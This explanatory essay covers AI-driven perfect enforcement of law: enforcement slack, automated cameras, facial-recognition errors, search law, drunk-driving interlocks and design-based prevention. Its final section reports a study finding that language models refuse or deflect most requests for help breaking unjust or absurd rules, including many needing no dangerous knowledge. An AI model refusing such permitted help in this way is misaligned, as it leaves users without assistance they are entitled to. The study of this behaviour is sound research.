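# Perfect Enforcement of Law by AI and the Loss of Discretion

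## Why laws are enforced incompletely, and what perfect enforcement means

Perfect enforcement means that the authorities either prevent every violation of a law or detect and punish every violation. No legal system achieves this. Most speeding goes undetected, tax agencies audit a small share of returns, and police officers let some people go with a warning. Enforcement slack is the gap between what the law forbids and what officials detect and punish.

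Since the late 1990s, some legal scholars have asked what happens when computers close that gap. Several of them think we would lose some protection of liberty, some room for protest, and one of the ways bad laws get changed. The obvious reply is that incomplete enforcement also lets officials punish one person and excuse another for the same act, and that a good law should be applied to everybody. The dispute stayed fairly abstract as long as enforcement needed people. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) attributes today's partial enforcement to the limited capacity of humans and their organisations, and thinks that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could find and penalise even the most minor infractions.

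### Where the slack comes from

Oei and Ring (2019), in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, use the term "fall-short space" for the informal leeway in which people break a rule and suffer no consequence. Their first example is a pumpkin stolen from a neighbour's porch. The thief can get away with it because the police never learn of the theft, or because they learn of it and let it pass. Both outcomes depend partly on luck, such as whether a patrol car drives by or whether the officer prefers a lecture to an arrest. They also depend partly on policy, such as the decision about how many patrols the neighbourhood gets.

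Many tax violations go undetected. An American who rents out a main home for fewer than 15 days a year need not report the rent. Someone who rents it out for 17 days must report it, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will probably never know, and might not think the case worth pursuing if it did. Oei and Ring distinguish the 14-day allowance, which Congress wrote into the statute, from the tolerance at 17 days, which exists because the IRS has limited information and money. Booking records from a rental website could end that tolerance but would not affect the allowance. The same lack of information lets much larger sums go untaxed. Banks report the interest they pay, so the IRS can check a return against their figures. No third party reports most self-employment income, and underreporting of it accounts for a significant part of all unpaid tax. The IRS could audit more people, but audits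 are expensive, and the audit rate for 2017 returns was 0.5%.

Detecting a violation does not guarantee enforcement, because pursuing it takes money and staff. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of automatic licence-plate readers, which raise so many alerts that officers frequently switch the readers off because they cannot follow up every alert. When sensors detect more violations than staff can handle, the bottleneck moves from detection to response, and enforcement stays incomplete until the response is automated too.

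Laws are also enforced incompletely because officials have discretion, the power to decide whether and how to apply a law in a particular case. A police officer can warn a first-time offender. An American prosecutor can drop a charge or bring a lighter one, and courts do not review that choice. Judges choose a sentence from the range a statute gives them. Jurors can refuse to convict. Oei and Ring report a 2019 felony marijuana case in Louisiana in which so many prospective jurors objected to the marijuana laws that the judge ran out of prospective jurors for the day and had to halt jury selection. The defendant pleaded to a misdemeanour instead.

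Oei and Ring attribute much deliberate leniency to defects in the laws themselves. Some laws are out of date. When Oei and Ring wrote, South Carolina still banned minors from playing pinball. Other laws are impossible to comply with fully, carry penalties that enforcers consider too harsh, or are unjust. Cheaper data would probably do little to revive the pinball law, because officials don't want to enforce it.

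Discretion can also be abused. Selective enforcement means enforcing a law against some violators and not others, whether out of mercy, for lack of staff, or because of a violator's race, poverty or political connections. How much room a law leaves for this depends partly on its wording. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a corpus of US local ordinances, scores laws by how much a person's exposure to enforcement depends on officials' choices rather than the person's own conduct. A law scores high only if its conditions are so vague or so commonly met that many people qualify as targets, and its wording leaves officials free to choose among them. A law that covers nearly everyone but requires uniform enforcement gives officials little to decide. Complete enforcement appeals to people who distrust officials because it limits officials' choices in this way, but the same limit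 alarms critics, since under such a law nearly everyone is liable and nobody can be let off.

Some lawmakers write laws that they don't expect to be applied to the letter. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, argues that a legislature can enact a rule it knows to be wrong on paper in order to get the behaviour it wants in practice. For example, it can set a speed limit somewhat below the speed it would accept. The tactic suits areas where law, politics or morals rule out a sanction big enough to force perfect compliance, such as a $500 fine for driving one mile per hour over the limit. William Stuntz, a criminal law scholar whom Oei and Ring cite, gave a less flattering explanation for overbroad criminal statutes, which is that legislators gain from looking tough and leave the hard choices to prosecutors. On either account, a machine that applied the law to the letter would produce a stricter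 regime than lawmakers had in mind.

### Penalties that assume rare detection

Sanctions can carry the same assumption. The expected penalty for a violation is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty:

expected penalty = p × F

Here p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the violation, and F is the fine. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one violation in 1,000. Each violation then costs the driver $0.20 on average, and a driver who speeds 1,000 times a year, or about three times a day, pays about $200. If a device in the car reported every violation and the fine stayed the same, the same driving would cost $200,000 a year. To restore the old expected penalty, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $0.20.

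Even then the driver's position would change, because the amount drivers pay under partial enforcement varies widely around the average. If each violation carries an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of a fine, about 37% of such drivers pay nothing over the year, another 37% pay $200, and the remaining 26% or so pay $400 or more. With complete detection and a 20-cent fine, they all pay exactly $200. If the fine stayed at $200 and every violation were detected, hardly anyone would keep speeding, so the $200,000 figure shows how severe the unchanged law would be, not what drivers would actually pay.

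The reason to combine high fines with rare detection is that raising the fine costs the state little, while raising the chance of detection takes patrols and courts. Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime, which modelled offenders as rational actors, is usually cited for the idea that the optimal amount of crime is not zero. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* followed in 1970. Oei and Ring build on Becker to argue that where a statute sets a high fine because detection is unlikely, better detection through cheap data may leave the fine higher than it should be.

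It is less clear how many real fines anybody calculated this way. Oei and Ring concede that optimal levels of penalty and enforcement are hard to determine in advance, and a legislature may never have had a figure for p in mind. The example still holds without the calculation. If people put up with a $200 fine because they paid it about once a year, we can infer little about whether they would accept it three times a day.

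In some fields, detection is already nearly complete, or could be. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) lists speed cameras, automatic air pollution monitors and satellites among the technologies that reduce the cost of monitoring to almost nothing. The brief's case study is Fresno, California, where smart water meters could detect every household violation of the outdoor watering rules. Yet policymakers often decline to adopt such tools, or use them inconsistently, so some enforcement remains incomplete even where the technical obstacle is gone. One explanation is that stricter enforcement hurts them politically.

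### Three kinds of perfect enforcement

*Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "perfect enforcement": perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction. Most of the technologies that prompted the article detected violations, such as red-light cameras and the web crawlers the American recording industry used to search for illegal copies of songs.

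Perfect prevention means that the forbidden act cannot happen, as with a car that will not start for a driver who has been drinking. Perfect surveillance means that the act can happen but the authorities always find out. The essay *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes an extreme case, "the Watcher", an imaginary technology that immediately and unerringly reports the perpetrator of virtually every crime. Perfect correction means that somebody undoes a violation after it happens or removes the means of repeating it, as when a court orders a manufacturer to delete a forbidden function from devices it has already sold. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) drew a similar three-way division. Calo's *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* illustrates it with traffic-light cameras, speed bumps, and a court order that eliminates an offending practice.

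Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), criticizes Mulligan for naming the three kinds but failing "to consider them separately". Rich writes about the impossibility structure, a government mandate that makes a class of crime practically impossible for everyone, and objects that Mulligan doesn't distinguish such mandates from measures that only make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Rich contrasts ordinary enforcement, where the message is that people "shouldn't" do something, with an impossibility structure, which ensures that they "can't".

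Detecting every violation still leaves room for choice and later review, which making violations impossible removes. A driver whom a camera catches every time has still chosen to speed, and may have had a good reason and a chance to explain it to a judge. If the car cannot exceed the limit, no violation occurs, so there is nothing for a prosecutor to drop or a court to review.

This matters most for civil disobedience, the open, conscientious breach of a law, meant to change that law or a policy. Calo's examples are Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay a tax, and Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama. Under perfect surveillance, both can still break the law and accept the punishment. Under perfect prevention, as Calo pictures it, Parks never gets to the front of the bus and the tax is deducted from Thoreau's pay. People who break a law in secret rely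 on imperfect detection, whereas open protesters expect to be seen and need, above all, to be able to commit the act. Kolt doubts that being able to break the law is enough. If sanctions are quick and certain, people who challenge a law may be penalized before they can make their case in court.

### From *Code* to AI agents

The debate started with Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) and its idea of regulation by architecture, which controls conduct through the design of software, devices or places instead of the threat of punishment. According to Calo, relatively little writing on the dangers of such regulation followed, at least outside intellectual property. Many legal scholars, including Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng, wanted more of it because they thought it less discriminatory or more effective.

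The worry returned in 2008, when Zittrain tied it to "tethered appliances", devices that stay connected to their makers and can be altered by them after the sale. Mulligan argued the same year that perfect enforcement eliminates discretion and makes unjust laws harder to change. In 2013, Rich proposed a framework for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of making a crime impossible, and tested it on a system meant to stop drunk drivers from driving. In 2019, Oei and Ring focused on data rather than devices, and predicted that leeway in enforcement would shrink fastest for less sophisticated people and for groups the authorities already target. Custers drew on evolutionary biology in 2023 to argue that a legal system needs some deviation from its rules to develop, much as a species needs genetic variation.

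By 2026, writing on perfect enforcement had turned to AI. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, treats complete compliance as one of two false ideals, the other being a law so precise that it yields a single correct answer in every case. Günther would not object to every technical control, and finds it hard to argue in public against a chip that stops a drunk driver. Günther's fear is that if such controls become widespread, people who never have to decide whether to obey may lose the ability to judge the rules at all. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, considers the same problem for AI systems that themselves follow the law. It accepts that some violations, including certain acts of civil disobedience, can be morally desirable, and warns that AI systems that never resist a law would create problems of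 their own. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* adds that governments may go further than they could with cameras and speed bumps and hand over discretion itself, letting AI agents decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

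## Detecting and punishing every violation automatically

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) defines automated law enforcement as a computer system that uses data from unattended sensors to determine that a crime has happened or is about to, and then responds. The response might be a warning, a message to the police or a punishment. The paper divides the work into three stages: surveillance, which detects possible violations; analysis, which identifies the person, decides on guilt and sets the sentence; and action, which carries the sentence out. Software can take over these stages one at a time, and many problems start where an automated stage passes its results to people.

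### A red-light camera from sensor to ticket

A red-light camera system can carry out all three stages. In Hartzog and colleagues' example, surveillance begins when a sensor detects a car entering the intersection on red, though many systems allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. The camera photographs the car as it enters and again in the middle of the intersection, and the system records the date, time and speed. In the analysis stage, software reads the licence plate and looks up the registered owner's address. In the action stage, a machine prints a ticket and mails it.

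A police officer would have decided whether to watch that corner, whether to stop a car that crossed a fraction of a second late and, after hearing the driver, whether to write a ticket or give a warning. With a camera, people make most of these decisions in advance. The city picks the corner when it installs the equipment, somebody sets the grace period, and the ticket goes out whatever the driver's reason was. An officer who stops a car also sees who is driving. A plate identifies only the owner, so the city must either fine the owner or compare the photograph with a driver's licence record.

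### Reading what nobody had time to read

Cameras long ago reduced the need for officers on the spot, but someone still had to look at the footage. According to files that Edward Snowden leaked, the British intelligence agency GCHQ collected webcam images from more than 1.8 million Yahoo accounts in six months of 2008. Hartzog and colleagues discuss this alongside James Clapper's defence of bulk collection. Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, compared the archives to a library where most of the books stay shut. That comparison is reassuring only while reading the archives takes too much work. AI can now go through images and messages that no analyst would have reached, so the size of an archive no longer protects the people whose data it holds.

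Local police have begun to work this way too. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes Real-Time Crime Centers in cities across the US, where surveillance cameras, licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors feed one command centre. The centres rely on video analytics, software that picks out people, objects and events in footage. Police use them to respond to emergencies as they happen and to search recordings when investigating past crimes, so footage that nobody would otherwise have watched can become evidence.

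Automated enforcement equipment is widespread in 2026 but far from covering everything. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) reports that nearly half of US states have automated enforcement of speed limits and red lights, and suggests that Russia may lead the world in speed cameras, with 18,413 by a 2023 count. Fixed cameras are expensive to buy and maintain, so the paper presents a substitute in which a smartphone estimates a car's speed, identifies the vehicle and reports it automatically. Licence-plate readers, which log every plate that comes into view with the time and place, are also spreading. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* describes residents in some cities angrily opposing the readers sold by Flock Safety, while city councils mostly buy more of them.

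Adding speed cameras may increase tickets only temporarily. *Data Enforced* (2021) followed 29 speed camera locations in Washington, DC. In the first month after installation, an average of 1.18% of passing traffic got a citation, and after a year the share was 0.79%. At three older sites with the highest citation rates in the city, it fell to as low as 0.5% after three years. Drivers evidently adjusted, although some may only have learned where to brake. They couldn't rely on knowing the camera locations if anybody's phone could be a speed camera.

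### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

In 2013, Hartzog and colleagues tested whether detecting speeding from sensor data is as simple as comparing two numbers. Their experiment, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, used speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer during an hour-long commute and a second dataset with the speed limits along the route. Working separately, 52 programmers each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers asked one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

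Every program processed data from the same drive. The Practical Ethics blog post *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in the hour, on a route where the police stationed at most two cars and often none. At $200 per ticket, the fines for one trip to work would exceed $100,000.

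The gap is so wide partly because of sampling. An officer with a speed gun measures a passing car's speed at one moment, so one stop produces one offence. An on-board sensor takes readings continuously, and the programmer has to decide whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or whether a run of them counts as one. If the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver stays above the limit for ten minutes, one program could issue 600 tickets and another just one. A posted limit of 55 doesn't specify which is right. Counting each unbroken run as one offence also produces odd results, because a driver who dips below the limit ten times during those ten minutes commits eleven offences instead of one.

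The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to ignore. Police usually tolerate 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica. A program that follows the letter of the law allows no margin, which is harsh even on careful drivers. Practical Ethics notes that the test car exceeded the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly to it.

Whoever picks the sampling rule and the tolerance decides what the speed limit means. In the experiment, students with no legal training made those choices. Police officers make the same kind of decision one stop at a time, in front of the driver, whereas a programmer makes it once for everybody. The researchers proposed that a legislature or police authority write a specification and test the code rigorously. When they presented the work, they also suggested a standards body and code that outsiders could inspect, according to Robohub's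 *We Robot Conference* (2013). When asked, the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, though one would accept it if she could build in a back door for herself.

A real city that sent one commuter 500 tickets would get complaints within days and change the code, so the upper end of the range is probably a poor guide to how deployed systems behave. Less extreme choices are more worrying, because a tolerance of 3 mph instead of 8 could stay in place for years without anyone voting on it.

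Analysis also has to deal with excuses. Many crimes allow a defence of necessity, for instance when a driver speeds to get someone to hospital, and Hartzog and colleagues objected that programmers would have to foresee all such cases. They also feared errors that a person would spot at once. For example, a car might slide through a stop sign on snow and record that it had stopped because its wheels had stopped turning. The first objection is weaker now, because a language model can read a driver's explanation and compare it with the law without a rule for that exact situation. But somebody still has to decide how forgiving the model should be, and a strict instruction would apply to every driver at once, much like the tolerance in the speeding programs.

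### False matches and ignored alerts

Mistakes about identity can do far more damage than mistakes about speed. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps. Officers arrested her at her home in Tennessee on July 14, 2025, over a bank fraud in North Dakota, after she was picked out by a facial recognition program that searches billions of internet photographs for likely matches. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, until a judge dismissed the charges on December 24.

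Police and prosecutors handled the case between the match and the arrest, so the system was not fully automated. The software's maker said that trained professionals had to corroborate its results independently, and Vagle thinks an ordinary investigation would readily have turned up the facts that cleared Lipps. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI tools. Automation bias, which Hartzog and colleagues had warned about ten years earlier, may partly explain what happened. People tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect that the computer is malfunctioning. Human review does little good unless the reviewers have both the time and the inclination to check the results.

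At the action stage, the chain more often breaks because there are too few staff, as with the licence-plate alerts that officers switch off. Speed cameras avoid this problem. Custers describes how, in many countries, the camera's signal goes to an agency that prints and sends the fine with almost no human work. Custers adds that if an online platform can easily trace offenders and the police don't follow up, the platform may block the users itself or change its design so that they can't offend again.

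Hartzog and colleagues expect a similar pressure inside government. Once cameras collect more data than people can analyse, officials have a reason to automate the analysis. If the analysis then flags more violations than people can punish, officials must either automate the punishment or knowingly ignore crimes. A city that buys cameras may therefore end up with more automation than it approved.

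### Why search law may not stop it

In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) asks whether the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, would forbid a search by software that burdens no innocent person. In his example, the government releases a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, to look for one particular document that the owner has no right to possess. If the worm finds the document, it reports back. Otherwise it deletes itself, and the owner never notices. In one respect this is the general search that the amendment's framers feared, because it goes through everyone's papers without any suspicion. Yet nobody breaks down a door, and no official reads an innocent person's letters. In the eighteenth century the state could not search everyone without also burdening everyone, so the framers never had to say whether they objected to the search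 itself or to the burden.

The Supreme Court has since partly accepted such searches. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it ruled that having a police dog sniff a car for drugs did not count as a search, because the dog could reveal only contraband. Security Boulevard's *AI and the Golden Age of Surveillance* (2025) asks whether the same reasoning would cover a technology that scanned every communication in the world and flagged only the illegal ones, and finds that AI now offers something close to that. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) lists methods already in use that resemble the worm, such as DNA matching, automated detection of child sexual abuse material, and geofence searches, which look for phones that were near a crime. Designers can make these tools withhold all information from the police until it is very likely that a person committed the offence,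 but the article objects that they detect crime too well.

The dog-sniff argument depends on the filter being accurate. The software in the West Fargo case exposed an innocent woman to arrest, and a court that treats a filter as harmless to innocent people must assume that such errors are rare.

In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Tokson on Artificial Intelligence and Near-Total Law Enforcement* (2026), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, imagines police systems that detect virtually all crimes committed outside the home. Tokson thinks fully automated surveillance may get around the Fourth Amendment's existing restrictions on pervasive surveillance. If so, judges would need new grounds for supervising it, and Tokson looks for some. Tokson doesn't want to ban the technology, since near-total deterrence of crime would be an enormous benefit. Tokson's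 earlier *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025) proposed that courts judging whether a police practice is reasonable should ask whether a human is in the loop during enforcement encounters and whether civilians have meaningful oversight of the program.

Courts still have some room to limit surveillance. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government carries out a search when it collects a person's cellphone location history. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* argues that the ruling provides a framework for challenging licence-plate readers, which also collect information about people not suspected of a crime. But agencies can buy some personal data from brokers instead of collecting it. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to restrict such purchases, passed the House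 of Representatives in 2024 but failed in the Senate, as The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* notes.

Suppliers may not be much of a check either. When the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

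### Keeping some inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues propose a conservation rule: whoever automates one stage of enforcement should preserve inefficiency and indeterminacy in another, in proportion to what the automation removed. Inefficiency means each case takes time and effort. Indeterminacy means the outcome isn't fixed in advance, usually because a person decides it. A city could keep a human reviewer, or limit by law what the equipment may do, much as police need authorisation to tap a phone. It could also tolerate countermeasures, such as masks that defeat facial recognition. Countermeasures seem the worst choice for a red-light camera, because a film that hides a licence plate from the camera would also help a driver who had just run someone over.

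In Modesto, California, a police officer named Steve Silva personally approved each ticket from the city's red-light cameras. About 40 cases arrived each morning and took him a few hours to check. He rejected about 20% of them, or eight a day, for reasons that included blurred pictures, a large vehicle blocking the view of the line, and cases that were "just real close". Only the close cases look like leniency. A better camera would fix the other problems, so human review of this kind may preserve less leniency than the 20% suggests.

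If "a few hours" means three, each case took four and a half minutes. At that rate, reviewing the 500 tickets from the single commute in the programming experiment would take 37.5 hours, about a full working week. No city could pay for that much review for every driver, which is partly what the proposal intends. The reviewer's time limits the number of tickets, so the city has to choose which violations matter. The limit holds only if unreviewed tickets are invalid and the reviewer has enough time to examine each case. An officer with 400 cases each morning would probably approve nearly all of them, and the city could still say that a human had checked each one.

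Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that bars automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer is at the scene, witnesses the violation and personally issues the ticket. This preserves the officer's decision but removes most of the reason to use a camera. If automated enforcement reduces crashes and injuries, as *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* maintains, some people will get hurt because the city did without it. Such a restriction also reduces income from fines. Philadelphia took in $17 million from red-light camera fines in 2013, and a city that relies on such income will be reluctant to slow its automated enforcement.

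Putting officers back on the street also brings back their prejudices. Hartzog and colleagues cite Elizabeth Joh, who points out that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and that the repeated stops alienate whole minority communities. Cameras could replace many of these stops. Hartzog and colleagues accept that removing discretion has advantages in some areas, but their rule gives no way to measure how much inefficiency is enough, or to tell when the bias it allows outweighs the mercy.

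A written tolerance would provide some of this leniency more easily. The camera's grace period already exempts every driver who is a fraction of a second late. Hartzog and colleagues favor inefficient enforcement partly because it means officials don't have to set rules in advance for what to forgive. But their own experiment suggests that officials can't avoid setting such rules, since even a tolerance of zero is a choice. A grace period also won't help a driver who ran the light by two seconds with a badly injured passenger in the car. That driver needs an appeal. According to Robohub's report of a discussion of the experiment, its moderator, Harry Surden, suggested that appealing an automated decision should be as easy as making one.

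## Making violations impossible through design

A driver can appeal a ticket from a red-light camera. If the car braked by itself at every red light, there would be no ticket to appeal. Lessig's *Code* brought this kind of control to lawyers' attention. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) uses as an epigraph Lessig's prediction that "the power of regulation will be relocated to a structure" with fundamentally different properties. That structure is software, which can regulate people by removing options. A law against copying songs relies on the threat of a penalty, which is unnecessary if a music player cannot copy them.

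A manufacturer normally has to build such a limit into a device before selling it. With what Zittrain calls tethered appliances, it can also add the limit later by sending new instructions to a device that somebody already owns. One of Zittrain's examples is a patent case that TiVo, a maker of video recorders, won against the satellite television company EchoStar. In 2006 a federal judge in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing recorders already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, but EchoStar could have complied remotely. The customers were not parties to the case and would have lost a function they had paid for.

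### When a crime counts as impossible

Rich defines an impossibility structure by three features. One is that the government must impose it, directly or through pressure such as withholding funds from carmakers that leave out a device. A law requiring window bars on every home would create an impossibility structure, but a homeowner who chooses to install them does not.

The measure must also make the crime practically impossible, so a red-light camera doesn't qualify. Even a camera that catches every offender works by deterrence, since the driver can still run the light and pay the fine. A rule that every car must detect red lights and brake for them would qualify, because it controls the car without trying to influence the driver's reasoning.

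Finally, the measure must apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. Judges already order convicted drunk drivers to use ignition interlocks, which keep a car from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample, and the conviction justifies that restriction. If the government requires an interlock in every new car, it needs another justification, because most of the people it restricts have done nothing wrong.

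### What prevention gains and loses

Preventing a crime spares the victim, and spares the state an investigation, a trial and the cost of imprisonment, which was a little under $24,000 a year by the figure Rich used. The would-be offender keeps their job and stays with their family. The police no longer choose whom to stop, so they can't choose by race, and they don't stop innocent people while looking for guilty ones. Rich adds that when hardly anyone commits an offence, people may come to see it as something one doesn't do.

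Many of the problems with this approach arise because devices can't apply some laws accurately. A device can enforce a speed limit because the limit is a number, but most crimes also depend on what the person intended or knew. Someone who takes a stranger's coat by mistake is not a thief, but a device that guards coats can't distinguish the mistake from theft. Its designers have to block some lawful acts, let some crimes through, or both. Prevention by design is therefore better suited to strict-liability offences, for which the prosecution need not prove what the offender intended or knew. Even an AI system that weighs context well would have to judge a person's intentions before the person acted.

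A clear rule can also be too broad. Suppose a city sets a speed limit on a road because most accidents there involve cars going faster than the limit. Some drivers could exceed it safely, but a device that holds every car to the limit prevents all of them from doing so.

Some crimes do more good than harm. Rich's examples include a ship's captain who enters an embargoed port to escape a storm. A prosecutor or a court can excuse the captain afterwards, but a preventive device needs a built-in exception, which other people may abuse.

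Rich also worries that prevention stifles debate about the rule. Trials are public, and an unfair one can turn people against a law. When violations are prevented, nobody is tried, and people may not realise that they have lost an option or that the government took it away. The law can then stay the same while public opinion changes, and nobody can break it to challenge it in court.

That worry seems stronger for a web filter than for a car. In the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration briefly required new cars to have an interlock that prevented driving unless the driver wore a seatbelt. Drivers noticed immediately. There were complaints of "Big Brotherism", and Congress forbade the Department of Transportation to require the device. The interlock is an imperfect precedent for preventing crime, though, because no state required drivers to wear seatbelts until New York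 did in 1984.

### Cars that test their drivers

Rich applies the framework to the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), which NHTSA and the car industry began developing in 2008 with a five-year budget of $10 million. The system would measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, with no tube to blow into, and stop the car from being driven if the level was over the legal limit. The developers hoped carmakers would install it voluntarily. Rich doubts that they would, and assesses a version that the government would require in all new cars.

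The potential benefit was large. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in 2009, almost a third of all US road deaths, and police made over 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010. A working system would also end sobriety checkpoints, where police stop everyone and typically arrest about 1% of drivers.

The system's accuracy determines whom it stops by mistake. The legal limit is 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, and the design specification allows an error of 0.0003. If the car does not start at a reading of 0.08 or above, a driver whose true level is 0.0802 may get a reading of 0.0799 and drive away. Rich therefore recommends a cut-off slightly below the limit. A cut-off of 0.0797 stops every driver over the limit, as long as the system stays within its specified error. But it may also stop some drivers who are within the law, with a true level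 between 0.0794 and 0.08.

Criminal courts make the opposite tradeoff, on the principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. Rich thinks reversing that principle is justified here because losing the use of a car for an evening is far less serious than a conviction, and because alcohol impairs driving even below the legal limit.

Malfunctions are harder to excuse, since they can strand people who have drunk nothing. If Americans started their cars 500 million times a day and the device wrongly refused one start in a million, it would strand 500 people every day, some of them on their way to work or to a doctor. Rich asks for strict reliability standards, annual inspections and a way to seek redress. Redress requires the car to keep a record, but that creates a privacy problem, because insurers would want the record and it could reveal that somebody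 regularly has a legal drink at lunch.

Rich leaves open whether a system that stops drunk people from driving should have an emergency override. He imagines a husband who is over the limit when nobody else can drive his pregnant wife to hospital. But drunk people judge emergencies badly, and if each override alerted the police, they would have to check every claim. Rich also suggests that without an override, the husband might decide not to drink that week.

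Some drivers will defeat the system anyway. Rich expects them to be the most determined offenders, so drunk driving must remain a crime and the police must keep looking for it. If the police stopped looking, the most dangerous drivers would face little risk of punishment.

Rich does not conclude that the government should require DADSS. He recommends tight limits on the use of its data and says the government should pay for the devices if it requires them. He calls drunk driving "a low hanging fruit" because the crime requires a machine and the law defines it by a measurement, but he finds that even this case raises "a tangle of constitutional, legal, and policy issues". He expects other crimes to raise more such issues, and warns that people who get used to one narrow device may examine the next less carefully.

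His figures also suggest a milder design, with the cut-off at 0.15. Of nearly 10,000 deaths in 2010 that involved drivers over the limit, more than 6,000 involved drivers above 0.15. This cut-off would target most of the deaths and leave borderline cases to police and juries, who are often sympathetic to drivers just over the limit.

In the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress directed NHTSA to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The agency published an early request for comments in January 2024 and missed the statute's November 2024 deadline for a final rule. The statute also permits systems that monitor how a person drives instead of measuring alcohol. Such a system might stop a driver who was only tired, so it would lack the feature that made DADSS an easy case.

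### Laws can be disobeyed

Lazar, a political philosopher, explains why banning an act differs from blocking it, even when both serve the same rule. A law sets limits from outside, and people can still choose to break it and risk a penalty. Software that people act through has what Lazar calls intermediary power, because it determines what they can do to or with each other. They cannot refuse to comply unless the designer has left them a way. In Meta's virtual world Horizon, for instance, the company put a boundary around each avatar that others cannot cross, rather than only forbidding users to grope one another's avatars.

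Law also depends on cooperation. Unless enforcement is nearly total, a government has to publicise a significant change in the law and give people time to adapt, and the change may fail if enough of them ignore it. A company can change its software for billions of users without any of them agreeing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which Lazar co-wrote, gives a different reason for valuing the "resistibility" of law: strict compliance can sometimes be unjust or harmful.

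People do get around devices such as digital locks and ignition interlocks, but this takes skill or persistence, whereas anyone can break a speed limit. The people who can still break a rule enforced by design are therefore the skilled or persistent, who do not necessarily have the best reasons for breaking it.

Lazar thinks intermediary power can be justified if it serves good ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. A speed limiter that an elected legislature ordered after public debate would be much easier to justify than one that a carmaker switched on overnight.

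Lazar's account also covers AI assistants. Lazar thinks the real target of safety training is the user, who loses the option of getting certain kinds of help, though companies usually present it as a way of controlling the model. The model has power too, because its written principles are ambiguous and sometimes conflict, so it decides much of what they forbid.

### Assistants that refuse to help

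In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models take account of a rule's merits when a user asks for help breaking it. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Some requests concerned sound rules and served as controls. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

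The researchers put the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. They also used GPT-5.4 to sort the answers into help, outright refusal and deflection, without showing it which model had written each one. Deflections offered sympathy or alternatives but left the user unable to do what they had asked. Two human reviewers agreed closely with this sorting.

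The models helped with 24.6% of the requests to break bad rules and 4.2% of the requests to break sound ones. The reported refusal rate for bad rules is the remaining 75.4%, which includes deflections. The models still failed to help 59.6% of the time when the researchers excluded requests that called for dangerous knowledge, such as hacking, which the models could have refused for reasons unrelated to the rule. The models often recognised the problem with the rule. According to the judging model, more than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, although human reviewers thought the judge counted such discussion too generously.

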